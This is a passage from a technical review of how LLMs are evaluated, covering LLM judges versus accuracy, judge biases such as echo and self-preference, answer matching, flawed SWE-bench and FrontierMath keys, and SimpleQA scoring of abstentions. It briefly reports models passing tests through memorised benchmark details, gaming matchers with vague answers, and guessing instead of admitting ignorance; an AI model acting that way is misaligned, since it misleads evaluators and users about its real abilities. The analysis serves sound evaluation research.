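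The figure for linear correlation is also ambiguous. The introduction gives R² above 0.87, but the results and the slides give R above 0.87, or R² above about 0.76. R is probably correct, because Remeli and Hardt name Pearson's R as their measure. But R can't be above 0.87 for every benchmark, since its average with this judge is 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.10.

The shares of the two kinds of pair don't add up to 100% either. Remeli and Hardt classify almost 58% of pairs as non-discriminative and 26% to 37%, depending on the benchmark, as discriminative, which leaves at least 5% unaccounted for. Some of the missing pairs may contain an answer that the researchers couldn't mark. If the discriminative shares are right and every other pair is non-discriminative, the non-discriminative share is 63% to 74%, and the judge's leanings matter more than they would at 58%. None of these problems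 changes the main result for the four benchmarks.

### Style and echo

To test for bias, Remeli and Hardt refitted the rankings with the Arena's four style features and a marker for answers from the judge's own model family. The correction slightly improved agreement with accuracy on MMLU-Pro and made little difference on the other benchmarks. Either style had little effect on the order of these models, or features that the correction left out affected the judge's preferences.

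The experiment with echo, needless repetition after a final answer, shows that such features exist. On 500 pairs of BBH answers, o3 chose answer A 65% of the time at first, 29% after Remeli and Hardt added echo to A, and 81% after they added it to B, a difference of 52 points between the two altered versions. On the discriminative pairs, the difference was seven points, and they detected no effect. But there were only 108 such pairs, and the 95% interval extends to 21 points, so echo might still matter somewhat there.

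Echo helps explain why rankings from non-discriminative pairs alone still followed accuracy. Weak models echo far more often. On BBH, GPT-4o never did, while the tiny Qwen3-0.6B did in 97.8% of its answers. If both answers are right and the judge prefers the one that stops at the proper point, it will usually favour the more accurate model, even though echo doesn't make an answer less correct. In almost half of the non-discriminative BBH pairs, exactly one answer had echo. Remeli and Hardt's ranking therefore relied partly on a flaw that most finished assistants probably don't have.

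### Self-preference and plain error

Judges may also prefer their own answers, which would distort a ranking that includes the judge or related models. This is difficult to measure because a strong model's answers are often better. Earlier researchers looked at questions the judge had answered wrongly, and counted it as bias if the judge still chose its own answer over a better one. But a judge that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the right solution, regardless of which model wrote the wrong one.

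*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's. If the judge is equally likely to choose either one, its mistake has nothing to do with authorship. On MMLU, for example, Llama-3.3-70B chose its own wrong answers with an average probability of 65%, and other models' wrong answers to the same questions with an average probability of about 42%. Only the 23-point difference counts as self-preference.

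After this correction, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference was left across 37,448 comparisons. Self-preference almost vanished on a set of maths problems but remained on MMLU, where seven of 11 judges still significantly favoured their own answers. The larger Qwen 2.5 models did so on several datasets. Most of the judges were open models from 2024, and other LLMs decided which answer was better on open-ended tasks, so the 10.4% figure may not apply to current judges.

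Difficulty in recognising right answers lowers q, the judge's skill in the decomposition, for every model. This shrinks the gap between two models but can't reverse it as long as the judge does better than chance and has no other bias. Self-preference helps one model at the expense of the rest, so it can change their ranking. If little self-preference remains after the correction, it is less surprising that Remeli and Hardt's adjustment for model family barely changed their rankings.

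### Why SOS-Bench can also be right

No one seems to have repeated either study under the other's conditions, so any attempt to reconcile their results has to rely on comparing their designs. The most obvious difference is what the judge had to decide. Remeli and Hardt asked the judge only which answer was more likely to be correct, while Feuer and colleagues used open-ended requests and had the judge consider style and completeness as well. Remeli and Hardt's task is closer to grading without an answer key than to expressing a preference.

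Whether preference rankings match accuracy also depends on how much the models differ. Remeli and Hardt's initial list runs from models with about a billion parameters or fewer to Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini. On SimpleQA, accuracy on attempted questions ranged from 4.4% to 53.8% across 11 models, an average gap of about five points between adjacent models. Alignment papers compare variants of one model, and their scores are often much closer. In the SOS-Bench experiments, for example, four of the five training methods scored within a point of one another on world knowledge.

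The decomposition shows how much this difference in gaps could matter. Suppose the judge picks the right answer on 85% of discriminative pairs, and 65% of all pairs are non-discriminative, which is near the low end of the range implied by Remeli and Hardt's figures. The table shows how often the judge must favour the less accurate model on non-discriminative pairs for that model to win overall.

| Accuracy gap | Preference needed to reverse the order |
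|---|---|
| 30 points | 66.2% |
| 10 points | 55.4% |
| 5 points | 52.7% |
| 1 point | 50.5% |

To reverse the ranking of two models 30 points apart, the judge would have to strongly prefer the worse model's style, and flaws such as echo are likely to make it favor the better model instead. Almost any preference for the worse model's style could reverse a one-point gap. Even a perfect judge would only raise the threshold for reversing a five-point gap from 52.7% to 53.8%. If asking only about correctness makes a ranking more accurate, that is probably mainly because the judge responds less to style when both answers are right or both are wrong.

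In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) found a reversal that involved no judge. They compared nine programs that estimate the probability that a comment is toxic, and counted a win for whichever estimate was closer to the correct label. When two programs were both right, the more confident one won. The least accurate program, at 75.4%, got the highest Bradley-Terry score because it output only 0 or 1. The rank correlation between accuracy and Bradley-Terry scores was −0.23. Rounding every output to 0 or 1 removed the reward for confidence and raised the correlation to 0.93. The programs were mostly older classifiers, and the correct labels were their majority vote, but as in the decomposition, a trait unrelated to accuracy decided the comparisons in which both programs were right.

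Remeli and Hardt checked whether excluding near-ties had inflated their results. When they restored the excluded models for GSM8K, the number of models rose from 27 to 41 and tau fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. But this small drop is weak evidence of how well the judge handles near-ties, because most of the 820 pairs formed by 41 models are still far apart. The 14 restored models add at least 14 pairs with a gap of less than a point. If the judge got half of those 14 wrong, it would make only seven errors, less than 1% of all pairs. The overall ranking would look almost as good even if the judge were guessing on the comparisons most like those in an alignment paper.

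*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) raises the same concern about search engines. It cites earlier work in which LLM judges did not reliably identify the best systems, even though several studies had reported strong correlations with human rankings. It leaves open whether judges can detect small but meaningful differences between strong systems.

The remaining difference is how the models were trained. Many of the models in Remeli and Hardt's study had been through some form of preference training, but Remeli and Hardt say explicitly that they did not test models optimised to win these comparisons. In the SimPO and SOS-Bench experiments, the researchers trained models on preferences and then measured success with a similar kind of judgment. In their summary for general readers, Remeli and Hardt call for more work to ensure that such comparisons can't easily be tricked.

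A direct test would be to collect responses from several variants of one SFT checkpoint to questions with known answers, then give the same pairs to the same judge with each prompt. If Remeli and Hardt's prompt recovered the accuracy ranking and Arena-Hard's didn't, the wording would be the main cause. If both failed, small gaps or training would be the more likely cause.

### Rankings and single choices

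A judge that ranks models well may still be bad at choosing between two answers. This matters in best-of-n selection, where a model writes several answers to one prompt and a judge picks the one to use. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, which many developers would accept. But choosing the highest-scoring answer achieved only 21.0% of the possible improvement over a random choice. The judge found the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

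Most of the agreement between the two sets of scores came from differences between prompts. Both sets were low for prompts that every model answered poorly, which doesn't help anyone choose between answers to the same prompt. For those answers, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so it gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores about two thirds of the time.

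When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, but the judge was no better at telling the original four answers apart. A wide range of models probably raises the correlations in Remeli and Hardt's study in a similar way. Both results would then describe the judge accurately, but only the harder comparison would be relevant to someone choosing between similar answers or models.

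The reference scores for the Arena prompts measure general quality, not correctness. Landesberg therefore repeated the test on 512 maths problems whose answers were marked right or wrong, and the judge's choices achieved 30% of the possible gain. On a sample of 500 Arena prompts, better judges achieved more of the possible gain, with results ranging from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2.

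Asking for comparisons instead of scores helped in one test but not in another. With two answers, GPT-5 achieved 21.1% of the possible gain when scoring and 61.2% when comparing, mainly because it rarely called a tie in comparisons. When it compared every pair among four answers, it did slightly worse than when scoring, though this test had only 40 prompts. Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can be the right measure for ranking whole models. But a preference dataset consists of individual choices, such as those PairRM made for SimPO's Instruct settings, so a good leaderboard correlation is weak evidence that a judge will produce good training data, though Landesberg did not test this.

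Conversely, a judge whose single verdicts seem poor can produce a good ranking. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five recent LLMs judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine models and checked the results against the human votes. For single verdicts, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was at most 0.30. Even so, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the models almost as the voters did, with a tau of 0.89, meaning two of the 36 model pairs were out of order.

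Averaging over many comparisons cancels noise but not a consistent leaning. GPT-6 Luna, another of the judges, had a tau of only 0.17. On 16 of the 23 pairs of models where voters had a clear favourite, its verdicts did not reliably favour the same model at any sample size Han and Kim tried, up to 100 verdicts per pair. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which are larger than Haiku, both had a tau of 0.67. Tau here measures agreement with voters' preferences, so a low tau doesn't mean that a judge is worse at recognising correct answers. But on open-ended prompts, when the judge is free to decide what "better" means, the choice of judge can change the order of a leaderboard.

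Checking a result with a second judge gave limited protection against errors. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including one that both got wrong. Requiring Luna to agree with either of them removed most of Luna's errors but left a conclusion for only eight of the 23 pairs.

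## Grading against a reference answer: what correctness scores get wrong

Accuracy, which Remeli and Hardt treat as the standard that a judge's ranking should match, is itself a measurement with errors. A model can score a point without knowing the answer. It can also lose a point for a correct answer because the grading program couldn't read it or the answer key was wrong. Some of these errors lower every model's score by a similar amount, while others depend on how a model writes and can change the ranking.

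### What the options give away

Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU are easy to mark because the model only has to name an option. But picking an answer from a list is a different task from producing one, and often easier. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much the options alone reveal about the answer. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on items it had not trained on.

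| Benchmark | Random guessing | Accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |

Picking the odd one out is a shortcut that worked well on an earlier, four-option version of TruthfulQA. The benchmark's developers then cut the options to two, but a trained classifier still reached 83%. GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of the older test HellaSwag, was slightly easier to solve this way than the original (93% against 87%). MMLU-Pro's ten options should make guessing much harder than MMLU's four, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options, and a trained classifier seems to recognise machine-written wrong answers fairly easily.

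These figures show what a model could exploit after training for that purpose, but ordinary models may not do so. Without fine-tuning, the same Qwen model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that can see the question may well rely on that instead.

### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the answer options. The model under test gets only the question and answers in its own words. A second model, the matcher, is given the question, this answer and the reference answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. Unlike a judge without a reference answer, the matcher doesn't have to solve the problem.

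They first tested this on MATH, where a rule-based program can mark free answers almost perfectly and a multiple-choice version of the questions also exists. They marked Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest questions with each method and compared the results with the program's marks. Scott's π, like Cohen's kappa, measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Scott's π |
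|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without a reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option marked true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice, all options shown together | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, option with the highest probability given only the question | 0.07 |

A model with 1.7 billion parameters graded far better with the reference answer than a model with 671 billion did without it. In ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the scoring errors were points given for questions that the model could not answer without being given options.

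A grading method can get the average about right and still mark many answers wrongly. The true-or-false version put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But at that level of accuracy, a π of 0.43 means that it gave the wrong mark on more than a quarter of the questions. The averages were close because the number of wrong answers it marked correct happened to roughly equal the number of correct answers it marked wrong.

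No program can mark the free-form answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, so human graders marked 800 responses from four frontier models, using web searches and calculators. The best matchers, which compare a response with the reference answer, agreed with the graders about as closely as the graders agreed with each other. Judges without a reference did worse. When DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini judged this way, more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers. But the human graders also worked from the reference answers, so a judge that rejected a mistaken reference would have been counted as wrong. The test therefore shows that matchers compare answers well, but not that the references are right.

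The choice of method changed the ranking of 17 models. When models had to answer freely, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell considerably on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. Chandak and colleagues think these proprietary models rose because developers optimise them for chat. That is plausible, but some of the smaller changes in rank on GPQA Diamond may be noise, since with only 126 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of over four percentage points.

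Some models might also gain undeserved points from the matcher by giving vague answers or several answers at once. Chandak and colleagues did not test for this, but they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a model that excels only under answer matching would arouse suspicion.

Answer matching also needs questions with a single right answer. Removing unsuitable questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond cut the datasets by more than half and left a larger share of science and technology questions. Remeli and Hardt used these filtered versions, so the close agreement they found there between judges and accuracy applies to the same narrow kind of question. With most matchers, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models tended to write longer responses when they saw the options, often solving the problem first and then starting again if their answer wasn't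 listed.

### Right answers in the wrong format

A grading program can mark a correct answer wrong because of how it is phrased. Suppose a model gets the bookshop problem right and writes "You'd pay $280 in total." A program that searches for the words "The answer is" doesn't find them and gives the response zero. A more lenient program that takes the last number in the response marks it correct. But if the model adds that this comes to $28 per book, the lenient program takes 28 as the answer and marks the response wrong.

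Marking correct answers wrong because of their format can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A solves 84% of the problems and puts 92% of its correct answers in the expected format, while model B solves 80% and formats 98% of its correct answers as expected. Their measured accuracies are 77.3% and 78.4%, so model B scores higher despite solving fewer problems. If each model formats its wrong answers as reliably as its correct ones, both would pass Remeli and Hardt's requirement that a program can read more than 90% of a model's answers.

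Failures to parse correct answers are especially likely to affect post-training papers, because each recipe changes how a model writes. A preference-trained model may lose points because it becomes chattier, as may have happened to some of the SimPO models on GSM8K. These failures can also make a method look better than it is. When a program grades the answers in reinforcement learning, it rewards only those it can parse, so part of the gain in accuracy may come from learning the format.

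Some benchmarks avoid misreading answers by requiring a strict format. In FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, the model must submit a Python function called "answer" that takes no parameters, contains no comments and runs within 30 seconds. A model that works out the right number but never submits it scores zero. The score therefore reflects instruction following as well as maths, which is fair if the test is meant to cover both.

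LLM graders can make format errors of their own. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), an LLM grades each answer from 1 to 5, and anything below 4 counts as incorrect. Malformed grader output also counts as incorrect, which the paper calls "a policy decision, not verified incorrectness". Malformed outputs and grades of 3 together made up 6.3% of the judgments on one dataset and 1.9% on another. They were most common when the researchers had requested answers in Hindi, so the rule may make models look worse in Hindi than they are.

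Graders with a reference answer can also be too strict about detail. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares an LLM grader with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The two agreed 88.3% of the time. In 10.8% of cases the grader rejected an answer that the humans accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted one that they rejected. GPT-4o's accuracy was therefore 62.1% according to the grader and 72.0% according to the humans. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the reference but less specific, so a model that writes briefly could lose more points than one that gives more detail.

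### Faulty tests and answer keys

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks based on real issues reported in Python projects. A model sees the description and the code, writes a fix, and passes if hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks, each reviewed independently by at least six software engineers. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, which the description never names, so a correct fix that uses another name fails before the tests can run.

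OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. Flawed tests are one reason a model would keep failing, so they are probably overrepresented in this sample. The 82 or so flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, and the audit didn't cover the 362 tasks outside this sample. Few of those can have tests that reject every right answer, since o3 solved them consistently. But some could have tests that accept wrong answers, which an audit of failures would miss.

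If no legitimate fix could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required an edit_only parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's history. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks, so a higher score could partly reflect more memorization of the training data.

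OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for an earlier benchmark, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing SWE-Bench Pro too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. These errors can lower or raise scores. Human reviewers thought that 9.4% of the tasks had tests that checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. The best model had reached 80.3%, but by that estimate only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so it must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark.

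FrontierMath had similar flaws, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted its problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June, together 42% of the original 350. This figure covers the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. Errors can be in the question as well as the answer, so the share of wrong answers in the key may be lower than 42%.

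Faulty keys need not change a ranking. If a share e of the questions reject every right answer, and these questions are otherwise typical, then

measured accuracy = (1 − e) × true accuracy

With e = 0.164, models with true accuracies of 85% and 80% score 71.1% and 66.9%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.2, but the order stays the same. When a paper compares several recipes applied to one SFT checkpoint, the models also share most of their training data, so memorised answers should affect them about equally. Comparisons between models from different companies are less reliable, because one model may have seen more of the benchmark than another.

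An LLM grader may not apply an incorrect reference answer consistently. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with incorrect ones and found that graders became unreliable when the reference contradicted what they had learned in training. A grader that overrules an incorrect reference may give the right score, but the same habit causes errors when the reference is correct and the grader is wrong.

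### Judges with a reference or a rubric

For open-ended requests, a researcher can give the judge one good answer as a reference, or a rubric listing what a good answer should contain. One reason to do this is that judges are otherwise too lenient. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers. Adding a reference changed as many as 85% of their decisions in some settings, and a comparison with a sample of human annotations suggests that the changes were generally for the better.

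Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, applied grading against a reference answer to pairs of answers. GPT-4o wrote the references, and 11 weaker open models acted as judges. The table shows how often the judges chose the same answer as human annotators, averaged over five datasets.

| Prompt | Reference | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
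| Basic prompt from earlier work | none | 72.3% |
| Shi and colleagues' own prompt | none | 73.7% |
| Earlier prompt with a reference | written by the judge | 73.3% |
| Earlier prompt with a reference | written by GPT-4o | 74.0% |
| RefMatch | written by GPT-4o | 77.7% |
| RefEval | written by GPT-4o | 79.1% |

Shi and colleagues report a gain of 6.8 points, the difference between the first and last rows. The gain over their own prompt without a reference is 5.4 points. In the earlier prompt, replacing the judge's own reference with GPT-4o's added less than a point, so a better reference seems to help little unless the judge also gets clear instructions for using it. On MT-Bench, RefEval did about as well as the best prompt without a reference (76.7% against 76.5%).

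In the RefEval prompt, Shi and colleagues tell the judge to check each answer's facts against the reference, but also to prefer brief answers and disfavor material that goes beyond the reference. In RefMatch, the judge picks the answer that is more similar to the reference. A correct answer that takes a different approach could lose under either prompt.

The result is still a preference score. A reference can raise q in the decomposition, but in the earlier example even a perfect q barely changed the win rate. When both answers are right or both are wrong, the judge must still choose one, and now it may favour the one that looks more like GPT-4o's answer. Answer matching would give both the same mark, so neither model would gain.

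Shi and colleagues also used the method for training. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on answers by DeepSeek-V3, then had each model judge its own outputs against those answers to produce preference pairs for DPO. These models scored 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points higher on Arena-Hard than models trained the same way but without references in the judging step. The gains over fine-tuning alone are less clear, because the abstract gives an average of 20.2 points on AlpacaEval but the introduction gives a maximum of 19.2. Both benchmarks measure preference, so these gains don't show that the models became more correct.

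A reference can make a judge worse when there are many good answers. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked judges to find errors in summaries of news articles. When the judges could see the article, a larger share of their complaints pointed to real errors. Adding a correct reference summary next to the article removed 82% of that improvement. A good summary can include facts that the reference leaves out, and the judges may have mistaken such differences for errors. The reference helped on questions with a single answer, but a summary is better checked against the article itself.

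Longer work judged against a rubric or reference usually receives a grade instead of being compared with another answer, and the grade depends on how severe the judge is. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) identifies other possible influences, including the order of the levels in the rubric and the score attached to the reference answer. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, three LLM judges from different developers grade each essay against a reference solution, and the median is the essay's score. As a check, the judges also grade the reference solution itself, a restatement of the facts, and the reference solution to a different case. The solution to the different case should be as well written as the reference but answers the wrong question, so a judge that gives it a high grade is rewarding style.

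Taking the median score limits the influence of one unusually harsh or lenient judge, but not the effect of errors that the judges share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports 92 errors by another automated judge on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Three LLM judges repeated its wrong verdicts 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. On the datasets compared, the median of the three never beat the most accurate single judge, and on a set of graded essays it was 12.8 points worse. The comparison somewhat favours the single judge, because the researchers chose it using the same data.

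## Refusals and "I don't know": SimpleQA and safety tests

Most correctness tests give a model zero points for declining to answer, the same as for a wrong answer. A model may abstain because it lacks the knowledge to answer, or refuse because answering would break a safety rule or a policy. Voters and LLM judges also tend to prefer a model that answers. Training a model to abstain when it lacks the knowledge, or to be more careful with dangerous requests, can therefore lower both its correctness and preference scores even when the training works as intended.

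A grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) gives the same grade to refusals, admissions of ignorance and answers too vague to check. This does little harm on trivia questions, where there is rarely a reason to refuse, but on questions about drugs or viruses it would hide whether a model lacked the knowledge or withheld it.

### SimpleQA's three grades

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Human trainers wrote each question to have a single answer that won't change over time, and a second trainer had to find the same answer independently. A question qualified only if at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong. After a third trainer answered a sample of 1,000 questions, Wei and colleagues estimated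 that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty.

An LLM grader compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia" alone is incorrect, but "Malia" counts as not attempted if the model adds that it is unsure of the other name. Hedging an answer doesn't change its grade, so a wrong name is incorrect even if the model says it isn't certain. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two.

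They report the share of all questions answered correctly, which is plain accuracy, and the share answered correctly among those attempted. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n questions not attempted, it equals

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

The SimpleQA paper also describes a score that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for an abstention, and deducts p points for an error. To see how much the choice matters, suppose model A attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 50 right, while model B attempts all 100 and gets 55 right.

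| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 55% |
| Correct given attempted | 83.3% | 55% |
| F-score | 62.5% | 55% |
| Points, with one deducted per error | 40 | 10 |
| Points, with nine deducted per error | −40 | −350 |

B scores higher only on plain accuracy. If both models give the same answers to the 60 questions that A attempts, B's other 40 answers add five right and 35 wrong. With a penalty of p points for each wrong answer, A scores 50 − 10p and B scores 55 − 45p, so A is ahead for any p above 1/7. B is therefore the better model only for someone who would accept seven more wrong answers to get one more right. With a penalty of nine points, a model that abstained on every question would score zero and beat both.

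Correct given attempted is easy to exploit, since a model that answers only one question and gets it right scores 100%. The F-score is harder to exploit but still rewards some guessing. Wei and colleagues prove that a guess with a better than even chance of being right always raises the expected F-score, but the actual threshold is usually lower. Each extra attempt adds one to the denominator, and adds two to the numerator if it is right, so a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. The threshold is therefore lower for weaker models. Model A would gain from any guess with a better than 31% chance of being right, while a model with an F-score of 10% would gain from any guess with a better than 5% chance.

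These reversals also occur with real models. The next table shows some SimpleQA results from 2024, in per cent. The last column is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which amounts to a penalty of one point per error.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | Correct given attempted | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | −5.4 |
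| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.6 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 44.5 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 0.9 | 90.5 | 8.7 | 8.6 | −81.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 8.2 | −14.5 |

(The paper prints 38.0 for GPT-4o's share correct given attempted, but its other columns give 38.6.)

GPT-4o scores nine points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on accuracy and three points higher on F-score, but does worse on the other two measures. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku have almost the same F-score, although GPT-4o mini answered 90% of the questions incorrectly and Claude 3 Haiku only 20%. The comparison may be slightly unfair to OpenAI, because the trainers selected questions that its models had got wrong.

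To abstain well, a model must be able to estimate how likely it is to be right. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence and found that answers given with more confidence were more often correct, but that the models consistently overstated their confidence. They also asked each question 100 times. For o1-preview, the share of attempts that produced the most common answer roughly matched how often that answer was correct. How often a model repeats an answer can therefore indicate when it should abstain, even when its stated confidence is unreliable.

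The treatment of abstentions may also partly explain why Remeli and Hardt found weaker agreement on SimpleQA. Claude models declined 36% to 62% of the questions, so the judge compared only pairs of attempted answers, and Remeli and Hardt checked its results against the share of attempted questions that each model answered correctly. In the example above, their judge would compare A and B only on the 60 questions that A attempted, where the two are equally good, while the accuracy ranking would put A 28 points ahead.

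### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that LLMs still hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, partly because of how most benchmarks count errors. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns the initial training on text. No pattern connects a person's name with a birthday, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned, and a wrong date looks just as plausible as the right one. They show mathematically that we should expect such errors even if the training text contains no mistakes. For instance, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this initial training.

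Post-training could then teach the model to admit ignorance, and here Kalai and colleagues blame the tests. Take a model that knows the answers to a share k of the questions and abstains on the rest. Its accuracy is k. An otherwise identical model that guesses on the rest, with a chance g of being right, has an accuracy of

k + (1 − k)g

This is higher than k whenever g is above zero, so a developer who picks the more accurate model will pick the one that guesses. If both models know 60% of the answers, guessing among four options raises accuracy from 60% to 70%. Guessing birthdays at random raises it only to 60.1% and produces almost 400 wrong dates per 1,000 questions. The incentive to guess is therefore much weaker on open questions with many possible answers than on multiple-choice tests, unless the model can make an educated guess.

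*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument and lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MATH, IFEval and SWE-bench among the benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. The standard reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the same problem. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) explains that this reward is one for a correct answer and zero for anything else, so a model can earn it with a lucky guess but never by abstaining.

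Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because they don't expect a few separate hallucination tests to outweigh them. A suitable penalty is easy to work out. If an error costs d points and a model has a chance p of being right, answering is worth p − (1 − p)d on average. To make answering worthwhile only when p is above some threshold t, set

d = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of one point, 75% requires three points, and 90% requires nine. A test that uses such a penalty should tell the model about it. Otherwise the test partly measures whether the model's usual level of caution suits the threshold.

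The prompt in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a newer test of factual knowledge, at least includes a general warning that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The test also has a fourth grade for partial answers, which are accurate but not detailed enough, so a model that gives the right year when the question asks for an exact date doesn't have to be graded as if it had made something up.

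The argument about incentives has limits. Claude 3 Haiku declined to answer 75% of the SimpleQA questions and GPT-4o mini less than 1%, although accuracy benchmarks were the norm for both developers. Developers can evidently train a model to abstain despite the leaderboards, and the theory doesn't measure how strongly developers respond to leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that preference optimisation and related methods have reduced some hallucinations, including common misconceptions, which fits the rise in TruthfulQA scores after SimPO.

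The choice of penalty is also partly arbitrary, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, and it can change which model ranks higher. GPT-4o beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet if the penalty for an error is below about 0.38 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 27%, and loses if the penalty is higher. A low threshold might suit someone looking for ideas to check later, but a doctor looking up a dose needs a much higher one.

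Evaluators can also have the model state its confidence and score that as well. One common rule gives a penalty of (q − a)², where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets an average penalty of 0.24 if it states 60%, and 0.40 if it claims to be certain. The model gets the lowest expected penalty by stating its actual chance of being right, and evaluators don't have to choose a threshold in advance.

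### How people and LLM judges rate refusals

New rules for counting errors would not change the incentives that preference scores create. In the user study reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants who encountered refusals were most satisfied with genuine answers, less with hallucinations, and least with refusals. Adding an explanation raised satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, but average satisfaction across all responses stayed slightly lower than among participants who saw no refusals.

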